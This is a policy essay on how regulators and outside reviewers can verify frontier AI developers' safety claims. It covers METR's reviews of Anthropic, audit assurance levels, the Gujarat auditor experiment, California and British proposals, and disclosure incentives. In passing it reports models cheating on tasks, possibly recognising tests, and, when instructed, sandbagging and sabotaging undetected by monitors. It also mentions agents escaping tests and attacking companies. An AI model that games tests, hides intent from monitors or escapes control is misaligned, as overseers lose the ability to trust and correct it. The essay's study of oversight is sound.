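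New tests contain mistakes too. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that an error in Zero Energy's router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, which gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. The network also had no human defenders, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' standard protections because it did not work well in the simulation. AISI published all this, so readers can judge the result. A regulator that wants developers to disclose the weaknesses of their tests should also disclose the weaknesses of its own.

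Testers also have to spend time on security. AISI changed its security arrangements after its incident in July, but wrote in October that some of that work was still unfinished.

### What METR could check at Anthropic

Rerunning tests or adding new ones cannot establish how a developer trained its model or what happened inside the company. METR has tried to check this in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. These were voluntary exercises rather than submissions to a regulator, and the models in both reviews below were already on the market.

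| | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of review | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | 11 February to 4 March 2026 |
| Non-public material | Unredacted report, draft internal review, test samples, a checklist of assumptions, one staff interview | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions |
| View of redactions | Justified on balance | All five justified, though some information in one could be public |
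| Main disagreements | The model might pursue harmful aims without revealing them in its written reasoning | The model may have recognised the tests, and Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of its abilities |
| Conclusion | Agreed that the risk was very low | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the first of these reports and covered Opus 4 and 4.1. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about the models. One was that the company had not penalised the models during training for writing down bad intentions. A model penalised for this might learn to act on bad intentions without writing them down, which would falsely reassure anyone monitoring its reasoning.

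Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. No test of the finished model would have reliably revealed this. But the correction came from Anthropic's own investigation, and a company that wanted to hide the problem could have repeated its first answer.

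METR also wanted to check whether employees agreed with Anthropic's answers, so it asked to interview people who had not seen those answers. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR completed only one interview before publication. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. If one in five knowledgeable employees had been aware of a problem, interviewing one of them at random would have had a 20% chance of uncovering it, and interviewing ten would have had an 89% chance. These figures assume that employees speak openly and are chosen at random, whereas METR relied on volunteers.

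Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much more computation it had effectively used for Opus 4 than for earlier models, but METR could not directly verify them. METR also considered testing Anthropic's monitoring software on its own collection of examples of model misbehaviour, but decided that the examples were too different from what Anthropic was monitoring for.

The review still improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Much of the value of such a review may come from these private exchanges, which let the developer correct a claim before anyone relies on it.

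### The limits of METR's agreement

METR was less satisfied with the evidence on Opus 4.6, although it accepted the overall conclusion. It was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals during testing. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios without analysing in depth how often the model recognised them as artificial.

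In its own tests of how long a task the models could complete, METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although it had not used identical methods for the two. Anthropic's assessment had missed some mild misbehaviour of this kind, so METR suspected that the assessment might have missed other kinds too.

Anthropic had relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees to establish the limits of the model's abilities. METR recommended tests that could rule out dangerous abilities more rigorously. It also recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of its internal use of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, instead of 10%. Inspecting logs is only useful if the developer looks at enough of them. If a model misbehaved in a single session, a random 10% sample of sessions would have a 10% chance of including it.

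METR wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer deciding before release would not have had that evidence, so METR's other objections would have mattered more.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review. METR reports that it reworded one minor point at Anthropic's request, to reveal less about training, and that in future it wants to limit such rights to redactions. METR (2026) has since reviewed a section of another Anthropic report, on the risks of AI automating research. It published an original and an updated review, and recommends the original, which covers the report as METR first received it. Publishing both versions lets readers see what the reviewer objected to before the developer made changes.

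### Levels of assurance

"Independently reviewed" could describe four days of testing or a year inside the company. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit, has therefore led a proposal for four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the levels by what the auditor can see and how much it must take on trust.

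| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor does | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Tests one system, reads documents and interviews key staff | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Repeats a sample of internal tests, removes safeguards, and reads logs and decision records | Sophisticated fraud, secret training runs, problems outside the sample |
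| AAL-3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | Has full access to models and staff, and continuously monitors major decisions and computing | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; at least as expensive as AAL-3 | Assumes active deception, inspects without warning and checks the hardware | Unknown methods of evasion, compromised chips |

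Brundage and colleagues describe these costs as very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 possible immediately and expected AAL-2 to be possible by the middle of the year if the field invested in it. They thought AAL-3 might follow in 2027, but AAL-4, which they compare to verifying an arms control treaty, looked infeasible to them.

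Only the two highest levels can reliably detect a company that is determined to deceive its auditor. An AAL-2 auditor can find carelessness and selective reporting but assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it, so a company that cheated as Volkswagen did could pass. But an AAL-2 audit would be well suited to finding weak reasoning and incomplete evidence, which accounted for most of the problems that METR found at Anthropic.

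METR's reviews combine features of AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR read unredacted arguments and questioned Anthropic closely, as an AAL-2 auditor would. But it did not report repeating a sample of Anthropic's own tests, and it took important facts on trust, as an AAL-1 auditor would.

Auditing all 40 reports a year in the staffing example at AAL-1 would cost $12–24 million. That is small compared with what developers spend on training, but a regulator would struggle to pay it from a normal staff budget. One audit of a company's general practices could support several releases if someone checked that nothing important had changed in between. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

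### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. A few days later, the company announced a partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm, whose evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expressed interest in a similar arrangement. When NPR reported on these plans at the end of the month, Anthropic's partnership was the first in the field to embed outside evaluators in a company.

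Embedded evaluators could notice problems that never reach a submission. They might see a bad result before the developer decides whether to report it, or hear employees discuss an incident. An evaluator at OpenAI might have learned of its agents' activity on the German wiki well before the public did, if the company had let them into the relevant meetings and message channels.

An evaluator working on site may still not see everything, and people outside the company may not hear what the evaluator finds. The value of the arrangement depends on whether evaluators can choose what to examine, keep copies of what they find and report it without the company's permission. Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, so it may not be independent.

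Hungary has proposed that the EU put its own safety teams inside frontier developers. Officials would have a clearer duty to report to the AI Office than contractors would, but the office is already short of specialists. It would need several at each company, since one person could not follow the company's security, biology and training work at once.

### What no reviewer can verify

A submission combines statements about the past, such as how a test went, with a prediction that the model will be safe in use. With enough access, a reviewer can verify the statements about the past, but the prediction depends on how well the tests represent future situations. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results show much beyond the specific settings of a test.

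Even a very large test can miss rare failures. If a certain failure never appeared in 54,000 test runs, its true rate could be as high as about one in 18,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model that performed ten million such tasks for customers would fail about 550 times. This calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, which they rarely are. In a clarification to Astra's system card, OpenAI acknowledged that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

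Better access to a model's reasoning may not solve the problem, since Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI did not find that Astra does this without being told to. But a reviewer could now read a complete and genuine log and still not know whether it showed what the model was trying to do.

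AISI used information about earlier incidents when it assessed Astra, and considers it valuable for finding similar failures. It calls detecting failures that no previous model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".

Testing still has value despite these limits. Mallen believes there is fairly strong evidence that current models that game their tasks do not do so to pursue long-term goals. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, considers test results among the best evidence available about a model's safety. A reviewer can reasonably rely on test results for the conditions the tests covered, but has to treat any conclusion about other conditions as a judgement.

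Some disagreements are about values, so better evidence will not settle them. OpenAI released Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, because the company regards the model's own alignment as the main safeguard. A reviewer can check that monitoring became harder, but has no test for whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points in a model's development where developers make such choices, and to require developers to explain each choice.

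Developers could make their predictions easier to check by writing them down before release. METR found few falsifiable predictions in the Opus 4.6 report and recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about how its models would perform. For example, if a developer predicted that its model would try to get round security controls in fewer than one in 100,000 coding sessions, a reviewer could check that against the logs three months later. The check would come too late to inform that release, but it would show how far to trust the developer's next prediction.

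## Who should do the checking, and who should be able to block a release?

AI developers usually choose their own verifiers and control what those verifiers see, and sometimes the verifiers need the developer's approval to publish. Auditing in most other industries has a similar weakness, because the audited company picks and pays the auditor. A trial in Indian factories provides the best evidence on whether this weakness matters.

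### Auditing polluters in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its pollution. Audit teams had to renew their certificates with the state's pollution regulator every two years, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

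Auditors and plants said an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors probably hadn't taken all the measurements they reported.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system. Engineering colleges then did "back-checks", repeating some of the auditors' measurements without warning.

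| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Back-checks | None that affected auditors | 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, in the second year only |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |

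Under the old system, auditors told the regulator that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, while back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also tended to report readings just below the limit, which were less likely to attract attention than very low ones.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants they audited under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

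Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or by 0.11 to 0.14 if a few extreme readings are capped. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think the regulator's penalties explain this, and honest audits seem to have changed the behaviour of the plants that expected to be punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% when a plant was at more than ten times the limit.

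### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment tested all the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues explain why they expected the changes to depend on one another. If a plant still chose its auditor, the auditor would have a reason to be lenient even with back-checks. Without back-checks, a better-paid auditor could still invent the readings. Random assignment would not help much if the fee was too low to cover the work.

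Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, but did not jump outside it. The researchers had not randomised the timing, however, so something else could have caused the jump. The trial does not prove that central payment would work if a government copied only that part.

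### Factories and frontier models

Pollution is much easier to check than a safety argument. The colleges measured the same pollutants in the same way as the auditor, usually within a couple of weeks, so a large and consistent gap between their readings suggested that the auditor's report was false. Two honest verifiers of an AI safety case could examine the same evidence and disagree about the risk. A regulator could still pay verifiers for getting facts right, such as whether a transcript supports the developer's description of it. But if it paid them for agreeing with a second verifier's conclusion, they might try to guess what that verifier would write.

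Gujarat also had far more auditors, with 42 firms in the first year and 34 in the second. Suppose a regulator has six AI verifiers but only two understand virology. A random draw among all six would send a biological safety claim to a verifier without that expertise two-thirds of the time. Drawing only from the two specialists would avoid that, but each would know it was likely to be assigned the same developer again.

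Back-checks would also take longer to expose a bad verifier. If a regulator repeated 20% of 40 annual audits, it would repeat eight, or just over one for each of the six verifiers. A careless verifier could work for years before the regulator had enough results to be sure its work was poor.

Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may work better where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. That probably applies to AI, since METR could raise some of its objections to Anthropic's risk reports only because it knew the company's earlier reports and models. But long assignments also give auditor and client time to become friendly.

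Verifiers would also face greater temptations than in the trial, where each plant had reported capital investment of less than about $2 million. A leading AI developer can offer a verifier's staff well-paid jobs and its managers years of other work, and random assignment would not prevent either.

These differences affect the design more than the basic lesson. The old system in Gujarat already had licences, rotation and the threat of losing a certificate, but auditors still filed false reports because the plants could hire other auditors.

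### The market for AI verifiers

The outside organisations that check frontier models include non-profits such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, and more recently the consulting firm Accenture. Basic audits of all 40 reports in the earlier staffing example would bring auditors $12–24 million a year, enough to support a few specialist organisations but not dozens.

In such a small market, a verifier depends heavily on each client. An audit team in Gujarat could take up to 15 plants a year, so a fully booked team that lost one plant lost about 7% of its work. A verifier with five equally large AI clients would lose 20% if one left.

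Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, so that the companies would want to keep working with them, according to CalMatters, a California news organisation. Even a verifier that took no fee could feel this pressure, because it cannot do its job unless the developer gives it access.

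Developers can limit access without breaking any agreement. METR reported having only limited access for an evaluation in 2024, according to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025). Researchers who test models without an invitation risk being banned. A June 2025 report by experts advising California, cited by the National Law Review, found that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening such bans. The experts suggested a legal "safe harbor" to protect people who test models in good faith.

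Contracts can also give developers control over publication, as Anthropic and OpenAI had over METR's findings. METR says its conclusions did not change, but such control makes it harder for readers to know whether a verifier with less money or a weaker reputation softened its findings before publishing them.

A central fund on the Gujarat model would stop verifiers depending on developers for fees, but they would still depend on them for access. To remove that dependence, a verifier would need a legal right to enter, a minimum time to work and permission to send its findings straight to the regulator. Repeating eight of the 40 audits would cost another $2.4–4.8 million a year. If ten developers split the total cost of the audits and repeats equally, each would pay about $1.4–2.9 million a year.

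### California's two new laws

California came close to requiring audits in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have made the largest developers hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. According to the California Legislature's summary, each developer would also have had to keep an unredacted copy of the audit report and give the Attorney General access on request. Developers could not have shown the state an edited version, though they would still have chosen the auditor.

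Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Jackson reports that Newsom's main objection was that it covered all large models, regardless of risk. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, relied on publication instead.

Two more laws followed in September 2026. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* explains that SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", which assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors and standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Registered auditors check whether AI systems comply with state law, which is narrower than checking whether they are safe, since a model that meets every legal requirement could still help someone make a weapon.

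Neither system is running yet. In an order issued on 18 September, Newsom told the Government Operations Agency to publish the application criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and to finish the main work on the auditor register by 1 December 2027. He also asked whether California should require developers to have their safety documents verified and to keep independent auditors in their laboratories. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) connects this change of course to public alarm about AI agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other companies.

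### The November recommendations

California's Government Operations Agency answered these questions on 18 November in a report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, written after consulting the state's emergency services office and four outside experts (Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich). The agency recommended that the state, rather than each company, set the basic safety standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment.

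CalMatters gives more detail on how this would work:

- The state would license verifiers, and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or technical skill.
- It would consider assigning verifiers to evaluations itself, instead of letting companies hire them.
- Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut their models down.
- State officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.
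- Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of 15 days.
- The state could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

Judging by the Gujarat trial, the agency gave its stronger recommendation to the wrong measure. It recommended licensing verifiers outright, though certificates had failed to keep Gujarat's auditors honest. It only asked the state to consider assigning verifiers, which was part of the package that worked in Gujarat. If California licensed verifiers but didn't assign them, a verifier would still know that it might lose a client over a harsh report.

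The agency also proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to help fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. A 10% surcharge on $12–24 million of fees would raise only $1.2–2.4 million. It would also add more to the price of a thorough audit than a quick one. The state could avoid this by charging each developer a fixed amount, whatever its audit cost.

Unlike a power to refuse a release, a shutdown order would be used after a model had started to cause trouble, when officials had evidence from real use and could rely less on prediction. But they could be too late to prevent the first serious harm, and the order would achieve little against a model whose weights were already public. Officials might also hesitate to switch off a widely used model because doing so could cause damage, for example to a hospital that depended on it.

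These are only recommendations. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work quickly on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the report's contribution to the debate on independent evaluation.

### Britain: a regulator that can say no

A committee of British MPs went further the same month. SCL, a British association for technology lawyers, summarises *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*, in which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The committee wants a new regulator with the power to:

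- require independent verification of a developer's safety claims;
- pause high-risk training and testing;
- delay or prohibit deployment;
- suspend a service if nobody can control its risks.

Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether its model meets it. Even an honest company might set that threshold too low for everyone else, because it receives the revenue from a release while other people bear much of the risk. The committee therefore wants independently scrutinised safety assessments before any high-risk deployment, and a new assessment whenever a system's abilities, safeguards or uses change materially.

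It would keep the regulator separate from the AI Security Institute. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, the Institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. There is a good reason to separate them, because the Institute currently depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, and a company might show less to testers who could also prohibit its product. But the regulator would act on the Institute's findings, so developers would soon become guarded with both. Separation would work better if the Institute also had a legal right of access, which the committee lists among the powers Britain lacks.

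The MPs also argue that safeguards would help the economy by giving small businesses the confidence to use AI. Using OECD productivity estimates, they calculate that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. But if a regulator held back useful models for months, businesses would lose some of these gains.

Parliament does not have to follow a committee's advice. Even if it did, a British regulator could only keep a model out of Britain. A developer might accept losing the British market rather than postpone a worldwide release, and people in Britain could still be harmed if someone abroad used the model to carry out a cyberattack.

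### Private verification, common standards and a federal law

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked in the Trump White House in 2025, prefers private verification to government licensing. He has proposed that government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify frontier developers. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would gain some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

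The case for having private bodies do the checking starts from the government's weaknesses. A private body can pay specialists more and change its tests without waiting for new regulations. If one body relies on a poor test, another can try something better, whereas a single regulator's mistake applies to every developer. A licensing agency could also end up protecting large companies from new competitors, who would struggle to pay for a long review. Politicians also couldn't misuse the power to veto a release if no official held it.

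But private bodies that compete for developers' business would have much the same incentive to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors had. Government could withdraw its authorisation from a lax body, as Gujarat's regulator could, but only if it noticed the problem. Back-checks by public testers would help it notice. The scheme could also let developers choose whether to join but not which body certifies them.

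Optional certification is also weak because a developer that expected a bad result would have an obvious reason to avoid it, unless the protection from lawsuits was worth more than the embarrassment. Audits were compulsory in the trial, yet around three in ten plants filed no report in a given year. Some had good reasons, such as having closed, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were among those that stayed away.

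Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body. Common standards would address the British committee's complaint that companies apply different thresholds, and would let reviewers compare results across developers. But most people who know how to write the tests work for the companies that would have to pass them. China's standard, which AI companies helped to draft, has the same weakness. A standards body would also need a regulator or a certification scheme to enforce its standards.

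Anthropic has drafted a federal bill. A federal law could replace separate state laws with one set of rules for developers. Legislators should be as sceptical of a bill written by a developer as of that developer's safety case. In particular, they should check whether the bill imposes duties that the company already fulfils and its competitors do not.

### The voluntary approach and its prospects

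President Trump's administration has so far relied on agreements with developers. The case for this is that rules written now might prove wrong within a year, and that companies have less reason to hide things from government testers if they don't fear a veto. Another argument is competition with China. CalMatters reports that Trump wants to speed up AI development for that reason and has called demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy". Founders and investors at a technology event in San Francisco, who are not neutral on the question, welcomed his hands-off policy, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026).

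The approach works only while companies cooperate, and Anthropic has already declined a government test of Mythos 5.1 in Britain. It is also hard for outsiders to assess because many details of the federal process are confidential, as Tucker (2026) notes in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*.

The midterm elections of November 2026 may not bring a compulsory federal system much closer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which is 290 and 67 if everyone votes, so any law Trump opposed would need support from many Republicans. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress, and Democrats will now govern 30 of them.

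### Error, delay, capture and political misuse

The proposals differ most in the mistakes they would probably lead to. The table is a judgement based on who holds power under each proposal, because no country has tried most of them on frontier models.

| Proposal | Error | Delay | Capture | Political misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British regulator | Too cautious, so it may hold back safe models | Longest, for every high-risk system | Officials rely on the industry's expertise | Ministers might lean on the regulator |
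| California's verifiers and shutdown orders | Verifiers may miss a danger, and orders may come late | Time for verification | High if companies hire verifiers, lower if the state assigns them | A governor might target a company |
| Ball's private certifiers | Too lenient | Short, because certifiers compete for clients | Highest | Lowest |
| Standards body | Tests fall behind new dangers | Short for each release, but standards take time to agree | Large developers shape the tests | Low, unless it gains legal force |
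| Voluntary federal testing | Testers miss what developers withhold | Up to 30 days | Testers need developers' goodwill | High, because the criteria are secret |

The value of a power to block releases depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose developers release 40 models a year and two are dangerous. A regulator that stops 80% of dangerous models and wrongly stops 10% of safe ones would block 1.6 dangerous models and 3.8 safe ones in an average year. The power would be worthwhile if a dangerous release did more than about 2.4 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay. If only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, that threshold would rise to about 125 times. People who expect catastrophes would consider the power worthwhile in both cases, but those who doubt them would probably reject it in the second.

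Regulators and verifiers also have incentives that push them toward different mistakes. An official who approves a dangerous model may face a public inquiry, but few people will notice if a useful model arrives six months late. A verifier paid by the developer has more to lose by raising a needless objection than by missing a danger, at least until something goes wrong. Giving the two jobs to different people could balance these pressures. A verifier independent of the developer would report the facts, and a regulator would decide what to do about them.

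Governments can misuse their power over AI models for political ends even when regulators have no formal veto. The US government had no licensing system for AI when it used export controls to take Anthropic's models out of service. A legal power with published criteria would have given Anthropic grounds to challenge the decision.

California's proposed shutdown power raises the same concern. Newsom is likely to run for president, and any governor with that ambition could gain by taking on an unpopular company or going easy on a major employer. The law could require officials to give written reasons, let the developer appeal to a court within days, and make each order lapse unless a judge renewed it. The British committee similarly wants firms, the public and Parliament to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and how to challenge them.

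A power to block releases could be much narrower than a requirement to license every model. The regulator could be allowed to hold a release only if an independent verifier had found an unresolved fault in a decisive claim, and only for a fixed period, such as 30 days at a time. Most releases would go ahead on schedule. A developer with a serious gap in its evidence would have to fill it before release, much as a drug company does when the FDA refuses its application. The choice of verifier would then matter even more, because a developer that could pick a lenient one would rarely face a hold.

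## What do developers gain or lose by disclosing?

The developer decides what goes into a submission, regardless of who checks it. It bases that decision partly on what it expects to lose by revealing a bad result and what it risks by hiding one. Economists have studied this choice for decades, but mostly for ordinary products and medicines. The AI laws that punish false statements are too new for anyone to know how well they work.

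### Why silence should look suspicious

Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, explained why companies might reveal everything about their products even if no law required it. Suppose six developers have each tested how often their model gives dangerous help and found rates of 0%, 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. Readers know the range but not which developer has which rate.

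If none of the six developers published its rate, readers would assume the average, 5%, for each. The three developers below 5% would therefore gain by publishing. Readers would then expect an average of 8% from the other three, so the developer with 6% would publish too. The remaining two average 9%, which would give the developer with 8% a reason to publish. Only the worst developer would stay silent, and readers could work out its rate anyway.

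The argument depends on several conditions:

- Readers can verify what a developer publishes, so it can withhold a result but can't invent one.
- Readers are sceptical and treat silence as bad news.
- Readers know that the developer has the result.

None of these fully holds for AI. Outsiders can verify some claims but not others. METR, for example, could not directly check Anthropic's figures on computation. If a developer with a rate of 8% can safely claim 2%, readers have little reason to believe a developer whose rate really is 2%, so that developer gains less by publishing.

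Regulators can train their staff to be sceptical, but customers may care more about price and performance than about a missing test. Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro for about three weeks before publishing the model's system card.

The last condition probably causes the most trouble, because outsiders rarely know which tests a developer has run. Suppose six more developers have models with the same range of rates but never ran the test, and readers can't tell them from the first six. If the developers with 8% and 10% don't publish, they join a silent group of eight whose average is only 6%. Both look safer than they are, so neither has a reason to publish.

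Regulators could make unreported results conspicuous by requiring every developer to run a common set of tests, or to register each safety test before starting it. The EU's Code of Practice is a partial step, since signatories commit to reporting all results that help explain a risk, but the AI Office would have to inspect a company's records to know whether any were missing. Registration would also add work for researchers, who often change a test as they learn how a model behaves and would have to explain each change.

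### Fines for false statements

A developer that cares only about money will misreport when its gain, *G*, is larger than the chance of detection, *p*, multiplied by the penalty, *F*:

*G* > *p* × *F*

The table is based on a hypothetical developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion that would gain $100 million by hiding a result that would delay a model's release. It shows the probability of detection at which the maximum fine for one violation would, on average, cancel out that gain.

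| Law | What it prohibits | Maximum fine | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management, or a large developer's compliance with its own framework | $1 million per violation | Even certainty is not enough |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Even certainty is not enough |
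| EU, AI Act | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (here $600 million) | About 17% |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits all frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its fines apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fines. The fines in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) also apply only to large developers. New York's rule on false claims, summarised in PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, resembles California's.

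Both states had considered higher fines. California's legislators cut their maximum from $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives New York's original figures as $10 million and $30 million. Even the higher fines would not have deterred the hypothetical developer from a single violation. A company could be fined for several violations, but California would need to impose the maximum fine 100 times to match the gain.

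The European fine is large enough in principle, but 3% is the maximum. If the developer expected to pay a third of that, $200 million, the fine would deter it only if the chance of being fined exceeded 50%. To impose the fine, the authority must detect the violation, decide to act and prove its case.

A reviewer who checks 45 of 400 claims at random has about an 11% chance of catching any particular false one. At those odds, even the maximum European fine would have an expected cost of about $68 million, less than the $100 million gain from the falsehood. Checking every decisive claim would deter this developer more than raising the fine slightly, because falsehoods worth that much are mostly in decisive claims.

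SB 53 also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The California State Assembly's analysis lists this exemption among the changes that narrowed the bill. It makes sense for a developer whose careful test turns out to be wrong, but it also gives a dishonest developer a defence that officials may struggle to disprove without seeing its internal messages.

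The AI Act is stricter, since it allows fines for negligent as well as intentional violations, and for incomplete as well as false answers. That gives companies a reason to check their work, but also to send the AI Office everything they have, which would make overlong submissions worse.

California's SB 53 fines companies for breaking their own safety frameworks, so a developer can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less or by keeping its commitments vague. A company that weakens its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, which may embarrass the company but doesn't prevent the change. Zhu found that most changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them, though this doesn't show that companies made the changes to avoid fines.

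The formula treats a company as one careful decision-maker, but the people who gain from a release on schedule may have left before anyone imposes a fine, or may be sure that nobody will catch them. The prospect of a large penalty did not stop Volkswagen's engineers from committing emissions fraud, for which the company agreed to pay $4.3 billion.

### Lost customers, lawsuits and lost markets

A developer caught misreporting risks losing sales as well as being fined. If the hypothetical company expected discovery to cost it $500 million in lost sales, on top of California's $1 million fine, misreporting would stop being profitable once the chance of detection reached about 20%. But customers can react only to what they hear about, so a regulator that finds a false statement in a confidential file and settles the matter privately removes most of this cost.

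Losing access to a market could be worse. Suppose the EU provides a fifth of the company's turnover, or $4 billion a year. If the Commission used its power to withdraw a model and the company lost all its European sales for three months, it would lose $1 billion in revenue, though not all of that would have been profit. The threat deters the company only if it believes the Commission would take a popular product away from European businesses.

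Lawsuits are the least predictable cost. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the company's promises about safe testing and the attack on Hugging Face. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Penalties would reach $100 million if a court found 20,000 violations by each of the two named defendants. For a company with millions of customers, the total would depend heavily on whether the court counts each misleading statement or each person misled.

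The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. This could take far more money than the fines in SB 53, but it is a weak deterrent by itself. A company with a one-in-six chance of losing a $100 million gain still expects to keep about $83 million. Misreporting remains profitable on average unless the company would lose more than it gained or is almost certain to be caught.

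### When a bad product is worth submitting

Approval creates a different incentive problem, which Aleksey Tetenov (2016) analysed in *An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing*. A company knows more about its product than the regulator does and chooses whether to pay for a test. If the product is worthless, the test will usually show this, but the product may still pass by luck. Suppose the test costs $10 million and approval is worth $1 billion. The company gains on average by submitting a worthless product if:

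chance of passing × $1 billion > $10 million

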